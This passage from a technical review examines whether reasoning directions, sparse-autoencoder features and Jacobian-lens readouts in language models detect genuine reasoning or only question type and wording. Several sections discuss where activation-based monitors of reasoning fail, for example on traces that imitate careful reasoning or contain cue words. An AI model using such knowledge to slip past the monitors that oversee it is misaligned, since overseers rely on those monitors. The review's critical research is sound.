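| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, recall | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
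| C-Eval humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

The largest gain on reasoning was Gemma2-9B's 15.5 points on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro. On the two maths sets, though, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo2 gained between 0 and 1.6 points. Only LLaMA3-8B improved by 4 points or more on all three reasoning sets. Gemma also gained 12.6 points on the recall part of MMLU-Pro, where it was steered in the opposite direction. Because opposite interventions both produced large gains on the same benchmark, the gains could partly reflect something other than reasoning, such as giving a valid answer within the 200-token limit. OLMo2 may have had trouble doing this, since its score of 11.3% before steering is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten options.

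The study doesn't include a random direction with its own tuned α, which would show how much of the gain comes from tuning alone. There is some evidence that the direction matters, because accuracy on the maths sets rose as α increased, while accuracy on the recall part of MMLU-Pro rose steadily as α fell. An arbitrary disturbance would be unlikely to produce these opposite trends. However, steering could also work as a hint about the type of question. If the vector makes later layers treat a prompt more like a calculation, the model may write out more steps even if the direction doesn't control reasoning in general.

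The procedure also requires knowing each question's type in advance, because the type determines the sign of α. A system that used it on unlabelled questions would have to classify them first, and would use the wrong sign for any it misclassified.

### The 184 failures

Hong and colleagues then looked at MMLU-Pro questions on which the projection conflicted with GPT-4o's reasoning score, such as a question with a low score and a positive projection. They kept the 184 that LLaMA3-8B had answered incorrectly. When they steered the model on each question toward the side that matched GPT-4o's score, accuracy rose from 0 to 0.21, which is about 39 correct answers. They took this as a sign that some errors occur because the model doesn't activate an ability it already has.

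Accuracy on these questions could only rise, because the researchers had selected ones the model answered incorrectly. Random guessing among the ten options would get about 18 of the 184 right. LLaMA3-8B ordinarily answers 24% to 41% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, depending on the part of the benchmark, so sampling new answers might also have corrected some errors. Hong and colleagues don't report results for steering with a random direction or for resampling without steering. They also don't say how many mismatched questions the model had answered correctly, or how many of those answers the same steering would have made wrong. So the increase in accuracy to 0.21 doesn't show that the direction identified the cause of the errors.

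In one of their examples, the question is how fast a sound wave of frequency 4f travels if a wave of frequency f travels at speed v. The model first answered v/4. It had correctly reduced the wavelength to a quarter, but failed to multiply it by the new frequency, 4f, to get the speed. When steered towards recall, it answered v and explained that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency. The researchers classed the original error as overthinking, but careful reasoning would also have given v, since the two changes cancel out. The first answer was a mistake in reasoning, and the projection alone could not have shown whether the model needed to recall a fact or finish the calculation.

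### Changing the numbers in familiar problems

GSM-Symbolic provides more direct evidence about processing. It varies the numbers and other details in 100 problem templates from GSM8K to make 50 versions of each. A model that had memorised GSM8K problems should do worse on the new versions. Because GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic contain the same kind of question, any difference in how steering affects them can't come simply from the difference between maths and trivia.

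Steering towards reasoning raised accuracy on both GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic in all four models. Steering towards recall lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a small step in that direction (α = −0.05) slightly improved accuracy on GSM8K. Hong and colleagues suggested that GSM8K had leaked into the training data, so the models could answer some of its problems from memory. This would explain why steering towards recall did less harm there.

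The pattern fits the researchers' account but doesn't rule out others. If the altered problems are harder for a model, any disturbance could damage performance on them more. Repeating the intervention with a random vector of the same length would test this. The researchers also infer memorisation from the difference in average accuracy. They don't show that the problems with negative projections are the ones the model fails when the numbers change, which would connect the readout with the alteration test.

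### How much the words alone reveal

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, August 2026) supplied the text baseline that the earlier study lacked. This single-author preprint covers one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers in each activation. Nabi calls the second class factual recall rather than memorisation, because a model could reach a fact by inference or solve a maths problem with a memorised template.

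Nabi first compared competition maths problems from MATH-500 with factual questions from PopQA. The maths problems were so much longer that token count alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing questions of almost equal length left only 20 examples, so he added maths problems from GSM8K and factual questions from TriviaQA, and matched the overall distribution of lengths instead. This gave him 200 questions of each kind. Length still separated them, but with an AUROC of only 0.66.

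He then computed the mean-difference direction at every layer and tested it on questions he had left out of the calculation. He compared it with a probe that used all 1,024 numbers and with a classifier that used only the words in each question, weighting each word by how often it appeared in the question and how rare it was elsewhere.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 64.8% | 0.66 |
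| Words only | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Mean-difference direction, best layer | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Full probe, best layer | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 48.8% | 0.48 |

The direction misclassified one of the 400 questions, and the words-only classifier misclassified 16. The words-only classifier's AUROC varied by about 0.011 between test folds, so the two are hard to tell apart by AUROC. Nabi interprets the advantage in accuracy as evidence that the activations contain more than word statistics. This is probably true, but the extra information need not concern reasoning. The words-only classifier learned its vocabulary from about 320 questions, while Qwen had already learned from its training data that "kilometres" and "miles" belong in similar texts. That knowledge would help classify a question containing a unit absent from those 320, before Qwen did any calculation.

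The results by layer support the explanation that the direction picks up differences in wording. It already had an AUROC of about 0.99 in the earliest layers. All the prompts used one template, so they probably ended in the same token. After a layer or two, the activations at that token would differ because of information that attention heads had moved there from the question, and an average over the question's words could be enough to separate the two classes. Multi-step reasoning usually needs more layers, so most of the separation probably appears before much of the reasoning could have happened.

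Nabi also argues that the distinction is close to one-dimensional, because the full probe did no better than the single direction. But with only one error in 400, there was so little room to improve that the test could hardly have revealed a second useful dimension. In the middle layers, the mean-difference direction and the probe's learned direction both separated the classes almost perfectly, even though their cosine fell to about 0.75, where 1 would mean they were identical. Several directions can therefore separate the classes, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model uses any particular one to switch between reasoning and recall.

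### Using the direction to shape training

Reinforcement learning for reasoning often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A model writes several answers to a problem, an automatic checker scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. Varied answers give the model more chances to find a solution, so some methods add a reward for novelty. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (June 2026), Xia, Shi and colleagues objected that an answer can be novel merely because it varies a memorised pattern. Their method, DiRL, uses the direction to decide which novelty to reward.

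They compute the direction once, before training, from the final layer at the last token of the prompt. Their question sets are similar to those of Hong and colleagues, but they also use a new GPT-4o rubric to split 7,500 competition maths problems. Problems that one standard formula solves score low, while those that need case analysis or an auxiliary construction score high. The rubric includes an explicit instruction not to raise a score because a problem contains numbers. Both classes therefore include mathematics, so the contrast depends less on topic.

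During training, the model writes 16 answers to each problem, and the checker gives each one r = +1 or −1. DiRL then adjusts the rewards in three steps:

1. It averages the final-layer activations over all the tokens of an answer and projects the average onto the direction. Answers with a positive projection form the reasoning group and the others form the memorisation group.
2. It estimates how training on each answer would change the model. For each token this estimate is W(e − p), where W is the matrix that links activations to the vocabulary, e marks the token the model wrote and p contains the probabilities it had predicted. Tokens whose activations align with the direction get more weight in the sum. An answer gets a high novelty score ν, scaled from 0 to 1, if its estimate points away from those of other answers in the reasoning group.
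3. It changes the reward to r + λν in the reasoning group and r − λν in the memorisation group.

At the recommended λ = 1.5, the direction can outweigh correctness. A wrong answer in the reasoning group with ν = 1 receives −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, while a correct answer in the memorisation group with ν = 1 receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so training would favour the wrong answer over the correct one.

Xia and colleagues used DiRL to train Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On MATH-500, accuracy with one attempt per problem was 68.5% for the smaller model and 83.0% for the larger, which is 3.9 and 5.6 points higher than with plain GRPO. The closest competitor, G²RL, also rewards novel training updates but doesn't use a reasoning direction. DiRL outperformed it by 1.5 and 3.7 points on MATH-500, and by 2.6 and 4.0 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each training step took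 13% to 18% longer than with GRPO.

DiRL compares even better with G²RL on GSM-Symbolic. The smaller model scored 77% with DiRL and 67% with G²RL, and the larger scored 93% and 80%. However, the smaller model's advantage shrank to one point, 47% against 46%, on the version with the strongest alterations. If DiRL had mainly taught the model to rely less on familiar surface patterns, we would expect the advantage to grow on that version.

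These gains suggest the method is useful, but don't show what the direction represents. The researchers removed parts of DiRL one at a time, including the division into two groups, and performance fell each time. They didn't try dividing the answers with a random direction or by a simple property such as length. Part of the gain could therefore come from having two groups with opposite incentives, rather than from separating reasoning from memorisation.

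Their analysis of competition problems also makes the group labels questionable. On AIME25, a difficult high-school maths contest, they classed only 35.8% of the smaller model's answers and 45.8% of the larger model's as reasoning after G²RL training. DiRL raised these shares to 40.0% and 60.0%, which was likely because its training had rewarded positive projections. If the labels were right, most of the answers after G²RL would come from memorisation, yet these models solved only 6.0% and 15.6% of the problems at the first attempt. A simpler explanation is that zero may be the wrong dividing line for averages over generated text, since the researchers derived the direction from the ends of prompts.

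### Conflicting results on stability

A fixed direction could become misleading as training changes the model. Xia and colleagues checked this by recomputing the direction at successive points during training. By the end, the recomputed direction was only 5.75° from the original in the smaller model and 4.86° in the larger. The original direction still classified questions about as well as before; accuracy fell from 0.926 to 0.924 in the smaller model and stayed above 0.84 in the larger.

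Nabi found that the direction changed much more between Qwen3-0.6B and a published version trained by GRPO on GSM8K. The cosine between the old and new mean-difference directions averaged 0.45 across layers, an angle of about 63°. It was high in the earliest layers and fell to 0.17 near layer 15. The activations as a whole also changed, and at the last layer the average cosine between a question's old and new activations was 0.49. Yet a direction recomputed on the trained model again separated the classes with an AUROC of 1.00.

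Nabi presents the stability of DiRL's direction as an assumption that its design leaves untested, but Xia and colleagues had tested it. Their results are more relevant to DiRL because they followed the same models through training, with a small learning rate and a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

It is also unclear whether Nabi's starting point was the model that the GRPO run started from. The *Model Card for Qwen3-0.6B-GRPO-GSM8K-Think-Liger* describes the trained model as a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, with GSM8K accuracy rising from 56.3% to 60.7%. Qwen had already post-trained that starting model. For instance, cmpatino evaluates it with thinking mode on and off in *Qwen3-0.6B + GRPO on GSM8K*. Nabi describes his starting point as a "custom Qwen3-0.6B base implementation", which may not be the same model. If it was an earlier version, the rotation would include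 changes that this GRPO run did not cause.

The old direction may still have worked after the 63° rotation. Its cosine with the new direction is 0.45, which is a substantial overlap, because two random directions in 1,024 dimensions usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Nabi tested each direction only on the model it came from. Anyone who wants to keep using a direction after training would need to test it on the new activations, as Xia and colleagues did.

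The direction separated the classes almost perfectly when Nabi contrasted maths with trivia, but its accuracy was only about 0.84 to 0.93 when both classes included maths problems. One would expect such a drop if much of the near-perfect separation came from recognising mathematics, but the models, layers and classification thresholds also differed, so topic may not explain all of it.

### The question or the processing

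These studies support the direction mainly as a measure of question type. Hong and colleagues and Nabi both measure it before the model has written anything, so a question gets one score whether the model goes on to solve it, guess or recite a solution. The score may reflect preparation for a certain kind of answer, and steering has opposite effects on maths and recall questions, which suggests that later layers use some of this information. If so, the direction is relevant to processing, but it still doesn't measure how the model arrived at a particular answer.

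Reasoning and recall are also unlikely to be opposite ends of a single direction. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf et al., 2025) found that when language models memorise incorrect training labels, the memorisation builds on the underlying reasoning mechanisms instead of overriding them. A model could then use both heavily for the same answer, and a single score could not distinguish this from using little of either.

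A direction that measured processing would have to give different projections for similar questions that the model solved in different ways. Researchers could find GSM8K problems that a model still solves after the numbers change and others that it solves only in their original form, then compare the projections of the original problems. Both groups would be short maths problems with similar vocabulary, so a direction that only detected the type of question would not separate them. Until a direction passes such a test, a high projection for a maths problem is weak evidence that the model worked out the answer.

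## Do sparse-autoencoder features detect reasoning or the words that accompany it?

Researchers have hoped that sparse autoencoders can separate reasoning from its vocabulary better than a single direction can, because an autoencoder learns thousands of features and some might respond to reasoning itself. Several groups have reported such features, but they usually found them by comparing reasoning text with other text. These texts also differ in vocabulary, so the features may be responding to words that are common in reasoning text.

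### Finding features through words like "alternatively"

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from the words that accompany reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model derived from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They compared R1's reasoning traces with reference solutions to the same problems and listed the words that were much more frequent in the traces. After removing words common in books, they chose ten by hand as signs of reasoning. Their examples of such vocabulary include "perhaps" for uncertainty, "however" for reflection and "alternatively" for exploration.

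They then trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the model's 19th layer and gave each feature a score:

ReasonScore = (share near the ten words) × H^0.7 − (share elsewhere)

Each share is the feature's fraction of the total average activation of all features. "Near" means from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it. H runs from 0 to 1 and measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words. Suppose a feature accounts for 2% of the activation near the words and 0.5% elsewhere. It scores 0.015 if it responds equally to all ten words (H = 1) and −0.005 if it responds to only one (H = 0).

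The researchers took the 200 highest-scoring features, read the passages that activated each one, and kept 46 that seemed to mark uncertainty, exploration or reflection. This procedure guarantees that the features are active around reasoning words, but it can't show whether they would be active during reasoning that uses other words.

Steering gave more direct evidence. Galichin and colleagues added each feature's direction to the activations at twice the feature's maximum value while the model wrote its answer. On MATH-500, nine of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 lowered it by at most two points or not at all, and eight lowered it by up to four points. They tested those nine, and one that shortened the traces, on three benchmarks. The table shows majority-vote accuracy over four answers for four of these features, with the average number of tokens in parentheses.

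| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12,400) | 93.2% (3,900) | 50.0% (7,900) |
| 4395, reflection | 56.7% (14,700) | 95.4% (4,100) | 52.0% (8,500) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14,100) | 94.0% (4,700) | 51.0% (9,000) |
| 61104, uncertainty | 66.7% (12,000) | 95.0% (3,600) | 53.0% (7,500) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11,100) | 93.0% (3,400) | 46.5% (6,700) |

The gains are small in absolute terms. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the rise of 13.4 points for feature 61104 is four more correct answers. The researchers also selected the features on MATH-500 and reported results on it, which favours features that did well by chance. Their summary pairs a gain of 2.2 points with traces that were 20.5% longer, but these figures come from different features, 4395 and 16778. Feature 61104 improved accuracy on all three benchmarks while shortening the traces, so longer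 traces can't explain every gain. But the researchers compared the steered model with an unsteered one, which doesn't show what steering equally strongly along an unrelated feature would do.

Galichin and colleagues also examined when the features appear. They trained an autoencoder on activations from the original Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary web text, then continued training it after switching to the reasoning model, to reasoning traces, or to both. They counted a feature as present if the autoencoder contained a direction whose cosine similarity with it was at least 0.7. None of the 46 features was present at the start or after switching only the model. Switching only the text produced 4% of them, and switching both produced 51% or 60%, depending on which was switched first.

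This is their best evidence against a purely lexical explanation, because the original Llama processed the same reasoning words but most of the features did not appear. However, only the reasoning model has learned to write those words at suitable points, so a direction that prepares it to write "wait" would show the same pattern. The combined condition also had two rounds of further training, while the others had one.

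The autoencoder also explains only part of the variance in the model's activations. The preprint reports 68.5%, and the conference version, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), reports 84.2% with almost the same number of active features. By either figure, a monitor that reads only these features misses a substantial part of the activations.

### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set out to falsify claims of this kind. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

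- **Reasoning specificity:** it activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation:** it doesn't activate on other text merely because the text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- **Semantic invariance:** it stays stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, tone or style but preserves the logic.

Together these come close to the definition of conceptual processing. Galichin and colleagues tested mainly for specificity.

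Ma and colleagues looked for candidate reasoning features by comparing activations on reasoning text with activations on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. The reasoning text came from s1K, which contains 1,000 hard maths problems with detailed traces, and from a set of general questions with written reasoning. They sampled 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded every feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked features by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of text divided by their pooled standard deviation. The top 100 features in each configuration became the candidates, with an average d between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

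The 14 main configurations paired each of the two reasoning collections with seven layers: three from Gemma-3-12B, three from Gemma-3-4B and one from DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B. Eight more configurations covered Llama-3.1-8B, two Gemma 2 models and two other ways of ranking features. For the DeepSeek model, Ma and colleagues used the autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained. But they chose features by Cohen's d rather than ReasonScore, so they did not directly test the 46 features.

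### Why sparse coding can favour a cue word

Before the experiments, Ma and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified model of a reasoning activation:

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is a direction for a cue that appears in every reasoning trace, such as the word "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between traces, such as the phrasing and the division into steps. It is random and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. After scaling, its energy (the sum of its squared coordinates) is b² on average.

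The sparse code z minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty, λ, times the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. When the dictionary directions are at right angles, the solution is simple: it moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that. A strong coordinate therefore survives with a small loss, while many weak ones disappear. The share of the varied energy that survives is at most

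√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b).

The quantity u is the ratio of the cutoff, λ/2, to the typical size of a varied coordinate, b/√(k − 1). If λ/b is 0.5, the cutoff is 0.25b. With 16 varied directions, each coordinate has a typical size of 0.25b, so u = 1. With 64, the typical size is half as large, so u = 2. The proof also contains an exact formula for the surviving share, which gives values well below the bound.

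| Varied directions (k − 1) | u | Upper bound on surviving share | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The cue's coordinate becomes a − λ/2, regardless of the number of other directions. If the cue and the varied part have the same total energy (a = b), the cue keeps three-quarters of its strength, or 56% of its energy. Ma and colleagues proved a similar result for autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the largest coordinates.

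The theorem explains how a feature could separate reasoning text from other text by a cue alone, even when the dictionary contains every direction needed to describe the rest. It doesn't show that the cue has to be a word. Sparse coding favours whatever all the traces share, and in the theorem's model they share only the cue. If a language model had one stable direction for revising an earlier step, the same calculation would preserve that direction too. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and only the experiments can show which kind of cue activates the features.

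### Inserting a few tokens

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated it most in the reasoning text and inserted a few into passages from the Pile. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage or inserting a three-token phrase. They compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by its strongest response.

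In the 14 main configurations, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features responded to inserted tokens, and in the other eight, between 43% and 96% did. With the autoencoder from Galichin and colleagues, 77% of the candidates chosen on the maths traces responded, as did 59% of those chosen on general questions. Three tokens make up less than 5% of a 64-token passage.

These percentages include effects as small as d = 0.2. Large effects (d ≥ 0.8) occurred in 23% to 66% of candidates in the main configurations but only 1% to 8% in the Gemma 2 models. Ma and colleagues also reported raw activations for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22. Inserting tokens raised the mean from 417 to 550, compared with 558 on reasoning text, and the median from 26 to 69, compared with 144. The inserted tokens therefore reproduced much, but not all, of the response in this case.

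A response to "wait" also doesn't prove that a feature detects only the word. In most writing, "wait, maybe" signals doubt, so a feature that tracked doubt might respond to it even in an unrelated passage. The test shows that these features can produce false positives, but not what else they respond to.

The method of choosing candidates probably contributed to the result. Maths traces and web text differ in topic and notation as well as reasoning, so many of the top 100 features may never have been plausible reasoning features. The two reasoning collections also produced different candidates, sharing only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features at a given layer in the Gemma 3 models. A general reasoning feature should have appeared on both lists, although a 64-token limit leaves little room for behaviour such as returning to an earlier step.

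### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some candidate features barely responded to inserted tokens. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these per configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples. Gemini received the tokens and passages that most activated each feature and proposed a description of what the feature detects. It then wrote ordinary text to fit the description, and paraphrased the original passages, keeping their reasoning but changing the wording.

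An ordinary passage counted as a false positive if it raised the feature's activation above half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped once it had found at least three of each, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature using all the evidence.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features from the main configurations as a genuine reasoning feature, and none of 126 more from the other configurations. It rated its confidence as high for 236 of the 248 verdicts. Most features responded to phrasing such as "I need to figure out" or "We are given".

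A feature in Gemma-3-4B shows how the search works. It activated on a passage in which the writer planned a subtraction: Jane has 7 stickers and gives 4 away, "So, the operation I need to perform is subtraction." When Gemini restated the problem without the first-person planning but still explained that the answer comes from subtracting 4 from 7, the feature no longer activated. It did activate on a passage about someone who had "comprehensively" stocked a break room with coffee beans and "thoroughly" organised the cables. This is good evidence that the feature responds to a style of writing rather than to arithmetic.

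Other counterexamples are less convincing. One text that counted as non-reasoning describes packing fragile china by wrapping the plates separately and then cushioning the cups. This plan has a goal and ordered steps, so one could reasonably call it reasoning. Another example for the same feature is a paraphrase about how powers of ten make large multiplications simpler. It apparently corresponds to a passage that multiplies 63 by 400 in steps, but the excerpt in the paper contains no worked multiplication. If a paraphrase leaves out the reasoning, a genuine reasoning feature should not activate on it either.

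The procedure also needs a positive control. Ma and colleagues didn't run it on a feature that should pass, such as a landmark feature that responds to the landmark's name and description, including in translation. A capable language model given ten rounds to find three counterexamples on each side might succeed for almost any feature. The result of 0 out of 248 is strong evidence that these features are imperfect detectors, but without that comparison it is hard to say how much worse they are than features for simpler concepts.

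Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three candidates, at the same relative strength that Galichin and colleagues had used.

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

No feature improved either score. Ma and colleagues describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, and 13.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Steering this strongly may simply have damaged the model's output. The two steering studies are compatible because Galichin and colleagues chose the strength after trials on their own model and then picked the best of 46 features, while Ma and colleagues tried one strength on three features.

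### When the cue is part of the reasoning

Ma and colleagues treat words and reasoning as compatible. A model's own output becomes its input for the next step, so writing "wait" can lead it to check a result it otherwise wouldn't have checked. A feature that only makes "wait" more likely could therefore improve the answer.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) describes a feature in DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B that is labelled as marking surprise, realisation or acknowledgement in conversation. Although the label describes a way of talking, amplifying the feature improved accuracy on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

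In other conditions, the words that accompany reasoning increase while the reasoning gets worse. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing the most active features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B made its continuations in thinking mode longer but less informative, with more comments on its own progress. The formatting of equations and final answers also broke down. The study concludes that reasoning depends on many coordinated features rather than a separate module.

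So a feature can be useful for steering without being a reliable detector. Someone who wants better answers may not care whether a feature works through a word or something deeper. But a monitor used to detect surface continuation must flag traces that imitate careful reasoning, and those traces would contain the cue words too. The false alarms that Ma and colleagues found are therefore a serious defect for monitoring.

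### Information spread across many features

Ma and colleagues restrict their conclusion to single features chosen by contrast. A feature might respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or many features might together carry the relevant information while each looks superficial.

*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a small study on the forum LessWrong, found a difference of this kind between individual features and the whole set. Its author wrote 688 short texts in matched groups, most of which expressed the same content in three forms, such as symbols, words and prose. The author ran the texts through GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B and identified the features most selective for each kind of text, called "specialist" features.

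A group of texts' specialists depended more on its form than its topic. When two groups shared a topic but not a form, the average overlap between their specialists was 0.151 in GPT-2 and 0.181 in Gemma, where 1 would mean identical sets. About a third of the pairs had no specialist in common. Across all features together, texts on the same topic were more alike than texts on different topics. In GPT-2, their average cosine similarity was 0.50, against 0.14 for different topics. In Gemma the gap was only 0.13, and texts grouped by topic only in the final layer the author examined.

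This supports the idea that selecting the most contrasting features favours surface form, even when the full set holds more information about content. It is limited evidence about reasoning, though, because texts on one topic often share vocabulary, and recognising a topic is much easier than working through a problem. A classifier that combined many features would also need to be compared with one that used only the text, since a words-only classifier labelled 96% of questions correctly when Nabi compared maths with trivia.

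### Features for a single word

If reasoning features only detected words, one would expect many features that each respond to a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched for such features among 3.9 million in six models. They based their definition on the 20 tokens that activated a feature most. The second-highest activation had to be at least 30% below the highest, at least 12 of the 20 tokens had to be one word or its variants, and the token had to be a complete word.

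Few features qualified. GPT-2 Small had 364, a number equal to 1.48% of the features in a single layer, and 91% of those 364 were in the earliest layer. The equivalent percentages were 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B. Ma and colleagues worked mainly with middle and late layers, so most of their token-sensitive candidates probably respond to groups of words or phrases rather than to one word.

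Cho and colleagues also deleted single-token features, which they identified with a separate method based on the features' directions. Deletion significantly lowered the model's score for the corresponding word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and autoencoder. In early layers it mainly disturbed later processing, while in late layers it changed the output directly. Most effects were small, but their size varied with the type of word. Only 13% of features for ordinary nouns changed the score by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of features for numbers.

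It also depends on how researchers trained the autoencoder. With the LlamaScope family, the word returned to within a factor of two of its earlier rank among the possible next tokens in 96% to 98% of cases after the deletion. Features from two other families were harder to replace. Ma and colleagues also used autoencoders from different sources across their configurations, so the lower token sensitivity of the Gemma 2 features could come from the model, the autoencoder or both.

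### Larger units than a token

Most sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct the activation at one token. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) that this objective rewards encoding details of wording and formatting, which compete with meaning for the limited number of features that can be active at once. In their examples, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" describes backtracking without the word "wait", while "Please wait by the entrance" contains the word but describes no backtracking.

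Other groups have also moved to larger units. Wang and colleagues describe step-level autoencoders, which reconstruct a whole reasoning step given the text before it, and turn-averaged ones, which combine the activations from a conversational turn. Their own chunk-level autoencoders average the activations over 32 to 512 tokens. They trained three versions on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Mean-Chunk reconstructs its input chunk's average activation. Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of a neighbouring chunk from the same document. The model processes the two chunks separately, so information they share is more useful for the prediction than exact wording. Joint-Chunk does both.

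The researchers sampled 1,000 features from each autoencoder to see how many represented more than surface form. A feature qualified if at least six of ten passages that strongly activated it shared a stable meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. For Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of the sampled features qualified, compared with 17.2% for a standard token-level autoencoder trained on the same amount of text.

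When reasoning cues were removed from the text, Mean-Chunk still detected 66% of the passages with backtracking, while two token-level autoencoders detected less than 5%. This is the result most relevant to Ma and colleagues' work. Mean-Chunk only reconstructs its own input, so the improvement doesn't require predicting a neighbouring passage. Averaging over a longer span seems to be enough to recover information that token-level features miss. However, these percentages measure only recall, and a detector's usefulness as a monitor also depends on how often it flags passages without backtracking.

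This weakens the case for thinking that sparse features can only follow cue words. But a feature that recognises backtracking in a text may not detect whether the model itself is backtracking. The sentence about the blocked route could come from a story about hikers, and a feature could correctly respond to its meaning without the model revising any reasoning of its own. A model could also write a passage about reconsidering its answer by following a familiar template, and a feature for the meaning of that passage would still activate.

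## Does the presence of a concept in the activations show that the model is using it?

If a readout can recover a concept from a model's activations, that shows only that the concept is decodable. It is a stronger claim that the concept is reportable, meaning the model can name it when asked, or that it is used, meaning that changing its representation changes what the model writes. A monitor for conceptual processing needs evidence that the model uses the concept.

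Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was evident but never named. With a Spanish passage, they could read "Spanish" from the activations about equally often in every task. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model and asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence they had inserted. The results were similar across eight passages.

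For the continuation, the researchers could decode the concept, but swapping the representation they decoded made no visible difference. The model must have used the fact that the text was Spanish, or it wouldn't have written Spanish, so it apparently relied on another part of its activations. This evidence is incomplete, though, because the researchers made the swap only at the tokens of the question, and the model could still have detected the language from the tokens of the passage.

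### How the J-space is found and read

Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models they studied. They looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. Suppose h is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. A small change in h alters the final-layer vector at t and at later positions, and a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian records by how much. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and 1,000 ordinary prompts:

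J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t

Averaging removes effects specific to one context, leaving a map from an activation to the words it generally makes the model more likely to write, now or later. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise the result and apply the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into token scores. The top-scoring tokens form the readout. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

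An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and scores the activation as if it came from the last layer. It works well in late layers but is less reliable in earlier ones. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Every token in the vocabulary has a J-lens vector at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so unrestricted combinations of these vectors could describe almost any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to sums of a few vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It holds readable content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, where it accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

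The researchers compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run unconsciously, and a small shared store, the workspace, makes selected information available to all of them.

### Swapping one concept for another

Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" by calculating how much of each J-lens vector an activation contained and exchanging the two amounts. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would then have 0.5 and 3, with everything at right angles to the two vectors unchanged. After the swap, the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, random swaps within a category produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

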